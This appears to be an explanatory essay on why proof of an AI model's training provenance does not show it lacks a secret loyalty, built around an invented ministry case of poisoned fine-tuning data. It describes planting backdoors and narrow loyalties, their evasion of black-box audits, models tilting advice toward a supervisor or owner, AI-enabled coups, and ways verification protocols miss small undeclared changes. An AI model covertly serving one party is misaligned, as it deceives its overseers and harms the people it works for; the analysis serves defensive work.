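# Why proof of how an AI model was trained is not proof that it has no hidden loyalty

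## Training provenance and secret loyalty: two different claims

An AI model's training provenance is the training run that produced it. A developer can keep a full record of a run, including its data, code and settings, and use tools from cryptography and computer security to prove that the model it deploys came from that run. A model has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to advance the interests of a particular person or group while concealing this from the people who legitimately oversee and use it. Proof of provenance is weaker evidence against a secret loyalty than people sometimes assume.

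In an invented case, a ministry buys a language model to draft briefings for its senior staff. The model comes with a certificate that ties it to a recorded training run on a recorded set of files. The ministry's technicians check the certificate and everything matches. Some months later, a clerk notices that whenever two departments quarrel over money, the briefings favour the one run by a certain deputy minister. An engineer at the developer had slipped examples of such briefings into the training data before the run began. The technicians check the certificate again and it is still valid, because the developer did train the model on exactly those files, including the engineer's examples.

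The certificate supports a claim about the model's history, namely that its weights came from that training run. (Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds.) The ministry wanted to know whether the weights hold a secret loyalty, which is a question about how the model will treat one person's interests, including in situations that no buyer has thought to test.

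The declared run is the training run as the developer has recorded it, and binding means proving that the deployed weights came from that run. In this case, the developer is the prover and the ministry is the verifier. The engineer carried out an in-run attack, which works through something the declared run contains. Replacing the finished weights with a different file would have been an out-of-run attack, because the deployed model would no longer have matched the record.

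### How a developer makes a model

The weights start as random numbers. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model trillions of words of text, much of it from the public web. The model predicts each next word from the words before it, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to make the right word more probable. By the end, the model can continue almost any text and has learned a great deal about the world, but it makes a poor assistant.

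Fine-tuning adjusts the model again using a much smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with the replies the developer wants. The engineer in the ministry case worked at this stage. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies instead of learning from supplied ones. Each reply gets a score, called the reward signal, which can come from people, a program or another model. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely, so whoever controls the scoring strongly influences what the model learns to do.

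In deployment, the developer runs the finished weights on servers, usually with a system prompt, which is a page or more of written instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A system prompt can change the model's behaviour a good deal without changing the weights, so a claim about where the weights came from does not cover the system prompt.

Every stage of training uses material from people, but who can tamper with that material depends on the stage. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that outsiders can reach pre-training by placing text on the public web, though they cannot control whether the developer's filters let it through. Most of the data for later stages is private, so tampering with it generally requires an insider, meaning anyone with legitimate access to training or deployment, from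 a contractor to the chief executive.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file. One widely used formula, SHA-256, turns any file, from a single sentence to a terabyte of training data, into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a developer publishes a dataset's hash and later edits the dataset, it will no longer match the published hash. A hash published to make such edits detectable is called a commitment. It fixes the file's content without revealing it.

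A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a private key. The signer uses this key, which nobody else should have, to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature means that this exact file was signed by the key's holder or by somebody who stole the key.

Some processors contain a private key and can sign a statement that a particular program ran on particular inputs and produced a particular output, each identified by its hash. This signed statement is called an attestation. It lets a verifier rely on the chip and its manufacturer rather than on the developer's word alone. A binding proof links such statements into a chain from the training data to the deployed weights.

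Hashes and signatures work equally well on a poisoned file and a clean one. The hash of the engineer's poisoned dataset is valid, and so is the developer's signature on it. These tools are much more useful against substitution, where an attacker trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it in for the legitimate one. Banerjee and Aarne consider checksums of the weights (in effect, hashes), together with signatures on the copies that developers save during training, the most promising defence against substitution.

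### What counts as a secret loyalty

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. That actor, which they call the principal, could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model.

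If the developer discloses the preference, for instance in a published document on how its model should behave, the loyalty is overt, and customers, journalists and regulators can object to it. If no particular actor benefits, the problem is closer to what researchers call emergent misalignment, where training produces harmful aims that nobody chose.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* is a summary of the same paper by the research organisation Forethought. Its definition of a secret loyalty requires that somebody planted the loyalty on purpose. But intention is hard to infer from behaviour. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) reports a more mundane version, in which eight frontier models, each working under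 a supervisor, tilted their business recommendations towards that supervisor's personal interests. Nobody had told the models to favour the supervisor, and the tilt appeared even when they were explicitly told to be objective.

An investigator would care whether the bias in a briefing was deliberate, though an official disadvantaged by it may not. A deliberate attack has a culprit and will often have left traces in a dataset, a log or a set of instructions, while an accidental bias may have left nothing that looks like tampering.

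Banerjee and Aarne divide planted behaviours into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. The mildest subversion in their scheme is systematic ideological bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. This bias shows up everywhere, so evaluators can find it by asking enough political questions. The next level is the basic backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, such as writing insecure code when a certain phrase appears. A backdoor can lie dormant through every test that doesn't include the trigger. The highest level is the sophisticated secret loyalty, which needs no trigger. A model with this loyalty works out in each situation what would help its principal and how to avoid getting caught.

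They add that a backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in how capable the model is. The attacker may poison the data in the same way for both, and a technique that produces a crude bias in a weak model might produce strategic scheming in a stronger one. If they are right, a verifier could not tell from a record of the training method alone which of the two to expect.

The deputy minister's model fits none of these categories well. Quarrels over money set it off, so it isn't biased across the board, but it has no fixed trigger phrase or fixed output. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) defines the missing category, a narrow secret loyalty, as an objective that favours a specific principal under a private activation condition, the circumstances in which the loyalty shows. In statistical terms, outputs that favour the principal become measurably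 more probable than in the model before tampering, but only when the condition is present. In the paper's models, the principal was a particular politician, and the condition was evidence that the user held extreme views that would benefit that politician if the user acted on them.

Lamerton and Roger place fixed-trigger backdoors, narrow loyalties and general loyalties on a single scale, by how wide a range of circumstances activates the malicious behaviour. Kwon and colleagues use two dimensions. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger to a model that continuously looks for openings, and action breadth runs from a single pre-specified act to whatever the model judges useful. The ministry's model has fairly narrow activation and somewhat broader action, since the engineer did not script every sentence that would help the deputy minister.

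### Why people worry about coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a more serious danger than a slanted briefing. Seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems take over enough of their work, a leader whose orders the systems follow can do without most of them. The systems' loyalty to that leader might be open. If it is secret, the systems can pass their security tests and enter military or government service, and the institutions that would have objected do not know about the loyalty.

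The principal in this scenario may well be someone at the top of the company. Banerjee and Aarne rate nation-states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, but they single out executives for scrutiny because senior leaders can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, also lists company leadership and state actors first. Its main concern is that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, a secretly loyal model could train its successor to have the same loyalty, and so on through later generations, with no further work by the attacker.

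### How hard a general loyalty is to instil

Planting a simple backdoor takes few resources. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. It is disputed whether planting a loyalty that generalises takes far more resources.

A secret loyalty may take much more training to instil than a backdoor, because a backdoor only has to link one pattern to one response, while a loyalty has to carry over to situations that no training example covered. Lamerton and Roger found that, under matched conditions, a fixed-trigger backdoor took hold almost completely in fewer than 1,000 training samples, while their narrow loyalty took hold slowly. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. For much the same reason, Banerjee and Aarne doubt that poisoned web text could instil a sophisticated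 loyalty, since the attacker has little control over what the model learns from it.

The opposing argument is that a large model's training data already covers heads of state and what they want, along with many accounts of people who secretly serve one side while seeming to serve another. Further training would only need to draw on this material, and a short instruction in a prompt can already get a model to play the part. But an attacker needs a loyalty that persists across conversations where nobody mentions it and survives any later training.

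*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that models already understand a principal's goals well enough, or soon will. It treats as more serious the risk that a loyalty will misgeneralise. In one well-known experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, and the resulting models endorsed violence and the enslavement of humans. An attacker trying to create a secretly loyal model would have failed if it behaved that way. Still, the essay finds little evidence that misgeneralisation will hinder attackers, and it cites two experiments in which the planted disposition stayed within its intended bounds.

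These two experiments are weak evidence about general loyalties. Lamerton and Roger studied a loyalty designed to be narrow, yet in one variant of their model the favouritism spread to other politicians who resembled the intended one. The other experiment instilled a warm sentiment towards a chosen subject, which is very different from a strategy for advancing anyone's interests.

Attempts at something broader exist but don't settle much. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, an unreviewed release by ShayanShamsi on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers small models with planted brand preferences, including one that champions the film *Shrek* whenever movies come up. Some of the models have broad activation and varied responses, but promoting a film takes no planning. *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a description of the two researchers' project stream at the research-training programme MATS,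 still lists how broad a test model's loyalty can be among the questions to explore.

Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on an attacker's behalf, though they thought models might gain these in the near future. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* revises this in part. It sets out conditions that must all hold before a secret loyalty can cause a catastrophe. The principal must be able to train the intended loyalty into the model, a condition the essay describes as met or nearly met. The model must be able to hide the loyalty, which is the least certain condition because developers can read a model's written reasoning and close off its private channels, as no one can with a human spy. The model must also be capable enough, and deployed in the right places, to do serious damage, a condition the essay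 predicts will be met once AI can automate AI research. On this account the risk becomes serious "probably within a few years".

The ministry's problem does not depend on any of these forecasts. A model can favour one deputy minister in one kind of dispute without having a long-range plan or a successor to corrupt, and Lamerton and Roger's test models show that current methods can produce a loyalty of roughly that breadth.

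## What a binding proof checks, step by step

When the ministry's technicians checked their certificate, they relied on a chain of smaller checks, from the files the developer trained on to the model that answers the ministry's requests. At each link the verifier has to trust somebody or something, which can differ from link to link.

### From the first commitment to the served model

Before training starts, the developer publishes a short hash that commits them to everything the run will use: the starting weights, the data, and a specification of the procedure, including its code, settings and random seeds. The verifier has to trust the hash function and some public record of when the hash appeared. But the commitment does not show that the developer used those files, because a dishonest developer can publish the hash of one dataset and train on another.

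If the developer hashed the dataset as a single file, proving anything about one example would require revealing the whole file. With a Merkle tree, the developer instead hashes each example, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains, the Merkle root. To prove later that an example belongs to the dataset, the developer reveals it along with one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, and the verifier recomputes the root. For a billion examples, the proof needs about thirty hashes, and the other examples stay private.

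Training takes in the committed files and produces the final weights. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. These divide the run into segments, and for each one a verifier can ask whether training the starting weights on the reported data produces the ending weights. This is the hardest link to check because training happens on the developer's machines, where the verifier can't observe it and, without further evidence, must rely on what the developer reports.

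Even an honest developer who repeats a training run will usually get slightly different weights. Processors round the result of every addition, so the last digits depend on the order of the additions, which varies between runs. A verifier must either tolerate small differences or require the developer to fix the order of every operation, which slows training.

Once training ends, the developer hashes the final weights and signs the hash. The verifier has to trust that nobody has stolen the signing key. The training record ends with the same hash, and that match, not the signature, ties the weights to the declared run.

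The last step is to check that the model in use has the signed weights. If the ministry runs the model on its own servers, its technicians can hash the file themselves, but if the developer runs it, the ministry sees only the answers. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) points out that a provider could pass an audit with one model and then deploy another. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a more mundane possibility, that a provider quietly serves a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one it advertises.

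Attested hardware can help by signing the hash of the weights that the server loaded, provided the verifier trusts the chip's manufacturer. The provider can instead attach a cryptographic proof to each answer showing that the committed weights produced it. These proofs have been slow. Xia and colleagues list one system that needs about 13 minutes to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Another handles at most 174 tokens a minute with a model of only 124 million parameters. They also list a company's claim of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. That would be fast enough for ordinary conversation, but the claim comes from a blog post that was not peer reviewed.

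### Re-running segments of the run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define what a proof for the training link has to achieve. They call it a Proof-of-Training-Data. Suppose a developer trains on a dataset D\* with settings M\* and gets the final weights W\*. The settings cover everything needed to reproduce the run, such as the model's design and the random seeds. The developer then gives the verifier a transcript, made up of a dataset, settings and checkpoints, that supposedly explains where W\* came from. A valid protocol meets two conditions:

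- If the transcript is honest, the verifier accepts it with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If the transcript names a different dataset D ≠ D\*, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − δ₂, whatever settings and checkpoints a cheat with feasible computing power has invented to go with it.

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are small error rates. In this definition, a cheater is someone who misreports the dataset, so a developer who trains on poisoned files and truthfully reports them has submitted an honest transcript.

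The simplest protocol would repeat the whole run, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as every AI developer combined. Choi and colleagues therefore have the verifier re-run only some segments. The verifier loads checkpoint Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the data reported for that segment, and compares the result Ŵᵢ with the reported checkpoint Wᵢ. The segment passes if

‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖) < ε,

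where the bars measure the distance between two sets of weights and ε is a chosen tolerance. The formula divides the gap by the average distance that the weights moved during the segment. A gap that is negligible when the weights have moved a long way would be suspicious if they had barely moved at all.

This test can be fooled. An attacker who knows the current weights can design training examples that push them in almost any direction, and so construct a false history that really does end at W\*. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues compute the run's random seed from the data itself:

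s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand).

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins strings end to end, and s_rand is a number the developer picks to allow several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example changes both unpredictably. The attacker therefore has to fix every example before knowing what weights the model will have when it trains on that example, and can't tailor the example to those weights.

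Re-running takes a lot of computing, so most segments need a lighter test. Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly overfit to the data they were just trained on. Right after a segment, the model predicts that segment's examples unusually well, but the effect fades. The verifier can look for this trace in every segment using 1% of the examples. These tests take about 1.3% of the computing used in the original run, not counting any re-running. The experiments, which included several simulated attacks, used a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and other models of up to a billion parameters. The verifier also has to see the data, the code and the weights, which few companies would willingly show to a rival government.

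Choi and colleagues claim only that their method defeats every attack published by then, not that it is provably secure. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, are more pessimistic about methods of this kind. They report that researchers have broken retraining-based schemes by forging records that survive retraining, and that nobody has yet fixed the weakness. They are concerned with a thief who steals a finished model and invents a training history to claim ownership, which is a somewhat different problem. The seed rule may well stop the known forgeries, but the support for it consists of an argument about hash functions and some fairly small experiments.

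A newer method moves most of the work to the developer. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside training. At every update, the program records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, and it replays a random selection of updates to check them. The fingerprint makes subtle cheating difficult because a false update must either show up in it or change so many weights that a replay will probably catch it. On a two-billion-parameter model, the method added at most 19% to training time and 11% to memory use.

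The program's weak point is that it runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma protect it by scrambling its code, and they assume that the developer cannot extract the code, alter it or imitate its behaviour. That assumption seems reasonable for their purpose, which was to make published research easier to trust. It is much less safe if the person suspected of cheating is a chief executive with a team of security engineers.

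### Attested hardware

A verifier can rely on a chip's record of the training instead of re-running any of it. The best-documented example is AICert, a demonstration by the startup Mithril Security and the non-profit Future of Life Institute. It uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in most servers. When the machine starts up, the chip records hashes of the firmware and critical system files, so a change to any of them changes the record. AICert then hashes the training code and data, fine-tunes the model, and hashes the resulting weights. The chip signs the result with a key that, according to Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0*, nobody can tamper with.

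AICert produces an AI bill of materials, a document listing what went into a model. Anyone who has the training files can hash them and compare the results with the hashes in the document. The verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the cloud company that hosts the machine, and AICert's own software.

Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier can confirm that the fine-tuning used the expected amount of computing, included no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors. The hashes can't establish that there are no backdoors, and later on the same page Aguirre and Millet acknowledge that the project has yet to address poisoned models and datasets. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* states more carefully that AICert certifies only that a particular piece of code ran on some data, and that somebody must independently verify the content of both.

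AICert also covers only fine-tuning, and at its release no third party had audited it or tested its robustness. Mithril Security does not appear to have developed it much further. A catalogue entry for Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), last updated from the code repository in May 2025, dates the latest code change to 25 June 2024, a month before the Future of Life Institute published its description of the tool. The project had not been marked as archived, but eleven months without a change suggests that it was more a finished demonstration than a maintained product.

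*AIBoMGen* (2026) extends the idea with an open-source training platform that produces bills of materials automatically. It argues that such an inventory is of little use for security or compliance unless something guarantees that it is true. EQTY Lab sells a product called Verifiable Compute, which it describes as a hardware-based notary that keeps a tamper-proof record of every data object and piece of code used in training and inference (running the finished model). As the vendor describes it, this is again a record of which files the computation used.

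### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private data used in it. The developer rewrites the computation as a long list of equations that all hold only if every step was right, then produces a short proof that it knows numbers satisfying them. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes the version for training as a proof that a model was trained according to some public algorithm. The verifier relies on the mathematics and a public checking program, so it doesn't have to trust a chip's manufacturer.

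Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one takes a great deal of computation. AI chips are built for fast, rounded arithmetic on short numbers, while the proofs need exact arithmetic, often on much longer numbers, and must account for every intermediate value in the computation. Training is harder to prove than inference because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, a training run is long, often randomised, and carries its state from each step to the next.

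The existing systems mostly prove a low-compute kind of fine-tuning called LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the large model unchanged. Xia and colleagues report that one such system takes two to four minutes to prove a single training step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. If the verifier accepts a proof of the type described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), then except with negligible probability the developer did not swap in unapproved examples, skip or reorder updates, or change the settings.

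*zkLLMPoT* (2026) needs far less computation because it proves something else. It shows that a committed set of weights reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chooses, which takes a single forward pass through the model however long the training lasted. Xia and colleagues report a time of 131 seconds for the operations it covers in a 13-billion-parameter model. Despite the words "proof of training" in its name, it does not bind the weights to the declared run, so a model trained on entirely different data would also pass if it scored well enough.

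### A design for the largest training runs

Pre-training a frontier model involves hundreds of billions of weights and a very large number of steps, so a thousandfold slowdown would make it infeasible. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that the developer train at nearly normal speed while publishing hashes of its intermediate results, and that the verifier later demand proofs for a random sample of them. The design is mainly meant to enforce limits on how much computing a developer may use, but it also binds weights to a declared run.

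The developer first publishes one commitment:

H( H(arch_spec) || MerkleRoot(dataset) || MerkleRoot(w0) )

The symbol || joins strings end to end, and w0 is the starting weights. arch_spec is a machine-readable description of one complete training step, including the model's layers, the numerical precision, the weight-update rule, and the seed that determines the data order. The verifier receives only a hash of arch_spec, which keeps the model's design secret. Earlier proofs of training generally exposed the training procedure because it was written into the public checking program. In this design, the program is generic and reads arch_spec as a private input.

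The genesis proof ties the developer's declared intention to an actual computation. Once the commitment is public, the verifier picks random positions in the dataset. The developer takes one full training step from w0 on the examples at those positions, and proves that the examples belong to the committed dataset and that the step followed arch_spec. The developer couldn't have prepared a fake step in advance because it didn't know which examples the verifier would pick. The weights after this step become the first link in a public chain of hashes.

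At every training step, the developer adds to the chain and publishes Merkle roots for six large tables of intermediate numbers for each layer of the model. A developer could in theory invent a consistent set of tables for a run that never took place, so the design also calls for an independent witness, a device that hashes the traffic on the network cables between the machines. The verifier therefore has to trust this hardware as well as the cryptography. In the stronger version of the design, the verifier owns the device. In the weaker version, it is a network card with firmware signed by its manufacturer.

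The verifier uses a secret random seed to select which training steps, layers within those steps, and table entries to inspect. It commits to the seed before training and reveals it only after the developer's chain is complete, so neither side can adjust its choices to suit the other's. For each selected step, the developer reloads the stored weights, reruns the step on ordinary processors, and supplies the numbers. The proof program checks that the numbers match the published roots and recomputes the selected entries, including the processor's rounding. Recomputing only a sample makes the proof roughly a hundred thousand times smaller than a proof of every entry.

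The number of entries to sample follows from a short calculation. If a fraction f of the entries in a table is wrong, one random entry misses the problem with probability 1 − f, and k independent entries all miss it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want this to be about 10⁻²⁰ when 1% of the entries are wrong. For small f the required sample is approximately

k ≈ ln(10²⁰) ÷ f = 46.05 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 4,605.

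If 1% of the table's entries deviate, a random sample of 4,605 entries misses all of them with probability 0.99^4,605, or about 8 × 10⁻²¹, so it catches the deviation with probability of about 1 − 10⁻²⁰. This probability doesn't depend on the size of the table, so a few thousand entries are enough even for a table with tens of millions.

The guarantee weakens quickly for smaller deviations. If only 0.1% of the entries are wrong, the same sample misses them all about 1% of the time, and if 0.01% are wrong, it misses them all more than half the time. Restoring the original certainty at 0.1% requires checking ten times as many entries.

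The figure of 10⁻²⁰ also applies only to a single table in a step that the verifier opens, and the verifier never opens most steps. If 1% of all steps are corrupt and the verifier samples 1,000, the probability that it misses every corrupt step is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or only about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. But if only one step in a run of 100,000 is corrupt, the verifier catches it just 1% of the time with the same number of samples. This hardly matters for limits on computing, because a developer that secretly trains a much bigger model has to cheat at nearly every step. But an insider who wants to slip in a small undeclared change may need to corrupt far fewer steps.

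Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of this comes from making the processors add numbers in a fixed order, which slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2% when they tested it on a much smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, running on eight processors. Hashing the tables would add an estimated 0.5 to 1.5%. Storage is cheaper, even though each copy of the weights is about 810 gigabytes and the developer would keep the latest hundred. To open older steps after the run, the developer would have to keep every copy or be able to recreate them exactly from checkpoints.

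The estimate includes about $326,000 for proofs, enough for thousands of small checks but only ten proofs of a complete step, each of which would take around seven hours on 1,024 processors. The paper estimates that 500 to 1,000 random challenges, meant to catch a determined cheat who might deviate anywhere, would cost $7–14 million. At $14 million, the challenges would more than double the highest estimate of the total cost. The low overhead therefore doesn't apply to an audit with the strongest detection odds.

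Nobody has built the system, so the "possible" in the paper's title is a prediction, though a carefully worked-out one. The paper lists thirteen open problems and estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years. The riskiest problem concerns backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust each weight. The paper says nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in the arithmetic that processors use, and suggests starting with a model of just a million parameters. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, the protocol would need a redesign.

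Several of the other problems are engineering problems, such as matching the traffic on the network cables to the tables it came from. Others are gaps in coverage. The design does not yet handle runs spread across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include some of the largest models now in use. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, so even a working version would not cover one of the stages where insiders have the most influence over what a model learns.

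## Why a valid proof does not show that a loyalty is absent

Even if engineers solved all thirteen open problems in that design, and a developer could efficiently prove every step of every training run, including reinforcement learning, the ministry's technicians would still accept the model that favours the deputy minister. A perfect proof would show how the developer computed the weights, and the engineer's examples were among the inputs to that computation.

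### The argument in symbols

In symbols, a training run is

W = T(D, M, s).

D is the data, M is the procedure (the starting weights, code, settings and reward definitions), and s is the random seed. T is the training process, and W is the resulting weights. A binding proof establishes that applying T to the D, M and s that the developer declared produces the deployed W.

Whether W has a secret loyalty depends on how W behaves in use, and the equation does not limit that behaviour. Every trained model satisfies an equation of this form, whether or not it has a secret loyalty.

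Suppose an insider adds examples that carry a loyalty before the developer commits to the data, turning D into D′. The developer trains on D′ as declared and gets W′ = T(D′, M, s), which has the loyalty. The developer then proves that W′ came from D′, M and s. That statement is true, so a sound proof system will certify it without any forgery. The same reasoning applies if the insider alters M.

A stricter protocol of the same kind wouldn't help. A protocol that turned away truthful transcripts because the data was poisoned would fail the definition that Choi and colleagues give. A clean run and a poisoned run, both truthfully reported, therefore pass at essentially the same rate. Bayes' rule shows what follows from this:

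P(loyal | accepted) ÷ P(clean | accepted) = [P(loyal) ÷ P(clean)] × [P(accepted | loyal) ÷ P(accepted | clean)].

If the loyalty came from the declared run, the last bracket equals 1, and accepting the proof does not change the odds.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that people can now train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models, and that these loyalties evade black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the model's answers. If the researchers who made such models had recorded the training runs and bound the weights to them, each model would have a valid proof of how it was trained.

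Better cryptography alone can't show that a loyalty is absent. A developer can in principle prove any statement about the weights W that a program can check, such as that the model gives a certain answer to a certain question. The developer could also prove the result of a program that reliably detected whether a set of weights held a secret loyalty, but nobody has such a program.

### An example with invented numbers

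An accepted proof is evidence against loyalties that attackers planted outside the declared run, so its overall value depends on how common those are. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 models (2%) have a secret loyalty. Attackers planted half of these through the declared run and half outside it, such as by swapping the finished weights. The binding check rejects 99 of the 100 models attacked outside the run and accepts the other 9,901 models.

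The verifier therefore accepts 9,800 clean models, all 100 models with an in-run loyalty, and one with an out-of-run loyalty. The chance that an accepted model is loyal is

(100 + 1) ÷ (9,800 + 100 + 1) = 101 ÷ 9,901 ≈ 1.02%.

Acceptance has roughly halved the chance of a loyalty, entirely by removing the out-of-run attacks. A rejection would be much more informative, since all 99 of the rejected models are loyal. (In practice some honest runs would fail as well, because of hardware noise or poor record-keeping.)

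If 90% of the loyalties are in-run, there are 180 in-run loyalties and only 20 out-of-run ones, of which an average of 0.2 are accepted. The chance that an accepted model has a hidden loyalty is then 180.2 ÷ 9,980.2, or about 1.81%. The certificate is as valid as before and the technicians have done the same work, but they have learned very little about whether the model has a loyalty.

In general, if p is the prior chance of a loyalty, q is the share of loyalties that are in-run, and e is the share of out-of-run attacks that slip through, the chance after acceptance is

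p(q + (1 − q)e) ÷ (1 − p(1 − q)(1 − e)).

Even a perfect binding, with e = 0, can't bring this below p × q, the chance of an in-run loyalty. Going from a 1% miss rate to none makes almost no difference:

| Invented case | In-run loyalties | Out-of-run loyalties | Chance after acceptance, 1% of out-of-run attacks missed | Chance after acceptance, none missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1% | 1% | 1.02% | 1.01% |
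| Mostly in-run | 1.8% | 0.2% | 1.81% | 1.80% |
| Even split, then half of the out-of-run attackers switch | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.51% | 1.51% |
| Even split, then all of them switch | 2% | 0% | 2.00% | 2.00% |

The last two rows allow for attackers who know that the developer will bind its weights. Those who can choose between an attack that the verifier catches 99% of the time and one that it never catches will presumably choose the second. Some attackers can't switch, such as a thief who can reach only the server that stores the finished weights. If they give up, fewer models will have a hidden loyalty.

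Nobody has measured what share of hidden loyalties are introduced during the declared training run, though there are reasons to think it is more than half. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main route for attacks. They give direct tampering with the weights lower priority because it is fairly easy to detect, though they do worry about swapped weights. Company leaders, one of the main concerns in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, can often change the declared run itself.

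The 1% miss rate for binding is also too low when the undeclared change is small. Choi and colleagues say that any method that uses much less compute than repeating the whole run will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. They focus on catching datasets that differ in a substantial fraction of their examples. A few hundred undeclared documents could be enough for a backdoor while making up a much smaller fraction of the dataset.

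### Confirming a hash without reading the file

So far we have assumed that the verifier knows what D and M contain. Often it won't, because a commitment lets it confirm a file's hash without reading the file.

In the zero-knowledge design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, for example, the training specification stays hidden from the verifier. If a future version also covered reinforcement learning, a developer could use a scoring program that gives higher marks to briefings that favour the deputy minister. The verifier would confirm that the developer had applied the committed scoring program correctly at every sampled step, but would not learn what the program rewarded.

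Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit when they write that the genesis proof, which covers the first training step, "says nothing about learning-theoretic properties", meaning roughly what the model learns and how well. They also offer a partial remedy. Before training, the developer can publish claims about the run, called ex-ante attestations, which later proofs enforce. For example, the developer might claim that a public classifier, a program that sorts text into acceptable and suspect, flags less than a certain fraction of the data. The proof system runs the classifier on a random sample of the committed dataset, and a standard statistical bound extends the result to the rest.

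A verifier could learn something this way about data it hasn't read, but only what the classifier can recognise. A limit on the flagged fraction is also poorly suited to catching rare examples. In the experiment Banerjee and Aarne cite, 250 documents planted a backdoor. They would make up 0.000025% of a dataset of a billion documents. Even if the classifier recognised every one of them, the flagged fraction would be far below any threshold a developer is likely to promise.

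The protocol by Choi and colleagues requires handing over the files, which solves this second problem but not the first. Even if the ministry's technicians had had the engineer's examples on their own disks, somebody would still have had to read them and realise what they were for.

### Comparisons with software security

Software engineers have dealt with versions of this problem for decades. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a flaw that Thompson had planted in a compiler, the program that translates the source code people write into the machine code computers run. When the compiler recognised the source code of the Unix login program, it added a hidden password that let him log in as any user.

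Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have spotted this, so Thompson added a second trick. The compiler also detected when it was compiling its own source code and inserted both tricks into the new copy. After compiling the altered source once, he could delete the malicious lines, and the existing compiler would still insert both tricks whenever somebody compiled the clean source.

A verifier who recompiled the published source with the official compiler would get the official program, including the hidden password. Faithfully repeating the declared process reproduces the compromise, as it does when a developer trains on poisoned data. Thompson began the lecture by suggesting that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software, and concluded that checking source code can't protect anyone from untrusted code.

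The comparison is weaker in where the flaw sits. Thompson's source code was clean, and the flaw was in the compiler used to build it. The engineer's slanted briefings were in the declared data, where a reader could in principle have found them. Thompson's attack also has a known defence, described in a later doctoral dissertation, which is to compile the compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler and compare the results. This works because the second compiler doesn't contain the tricks. It would fail with poisoned data, because a second developer who trained on the same files with independent software would probably also get a model that favoured the deputy minister.

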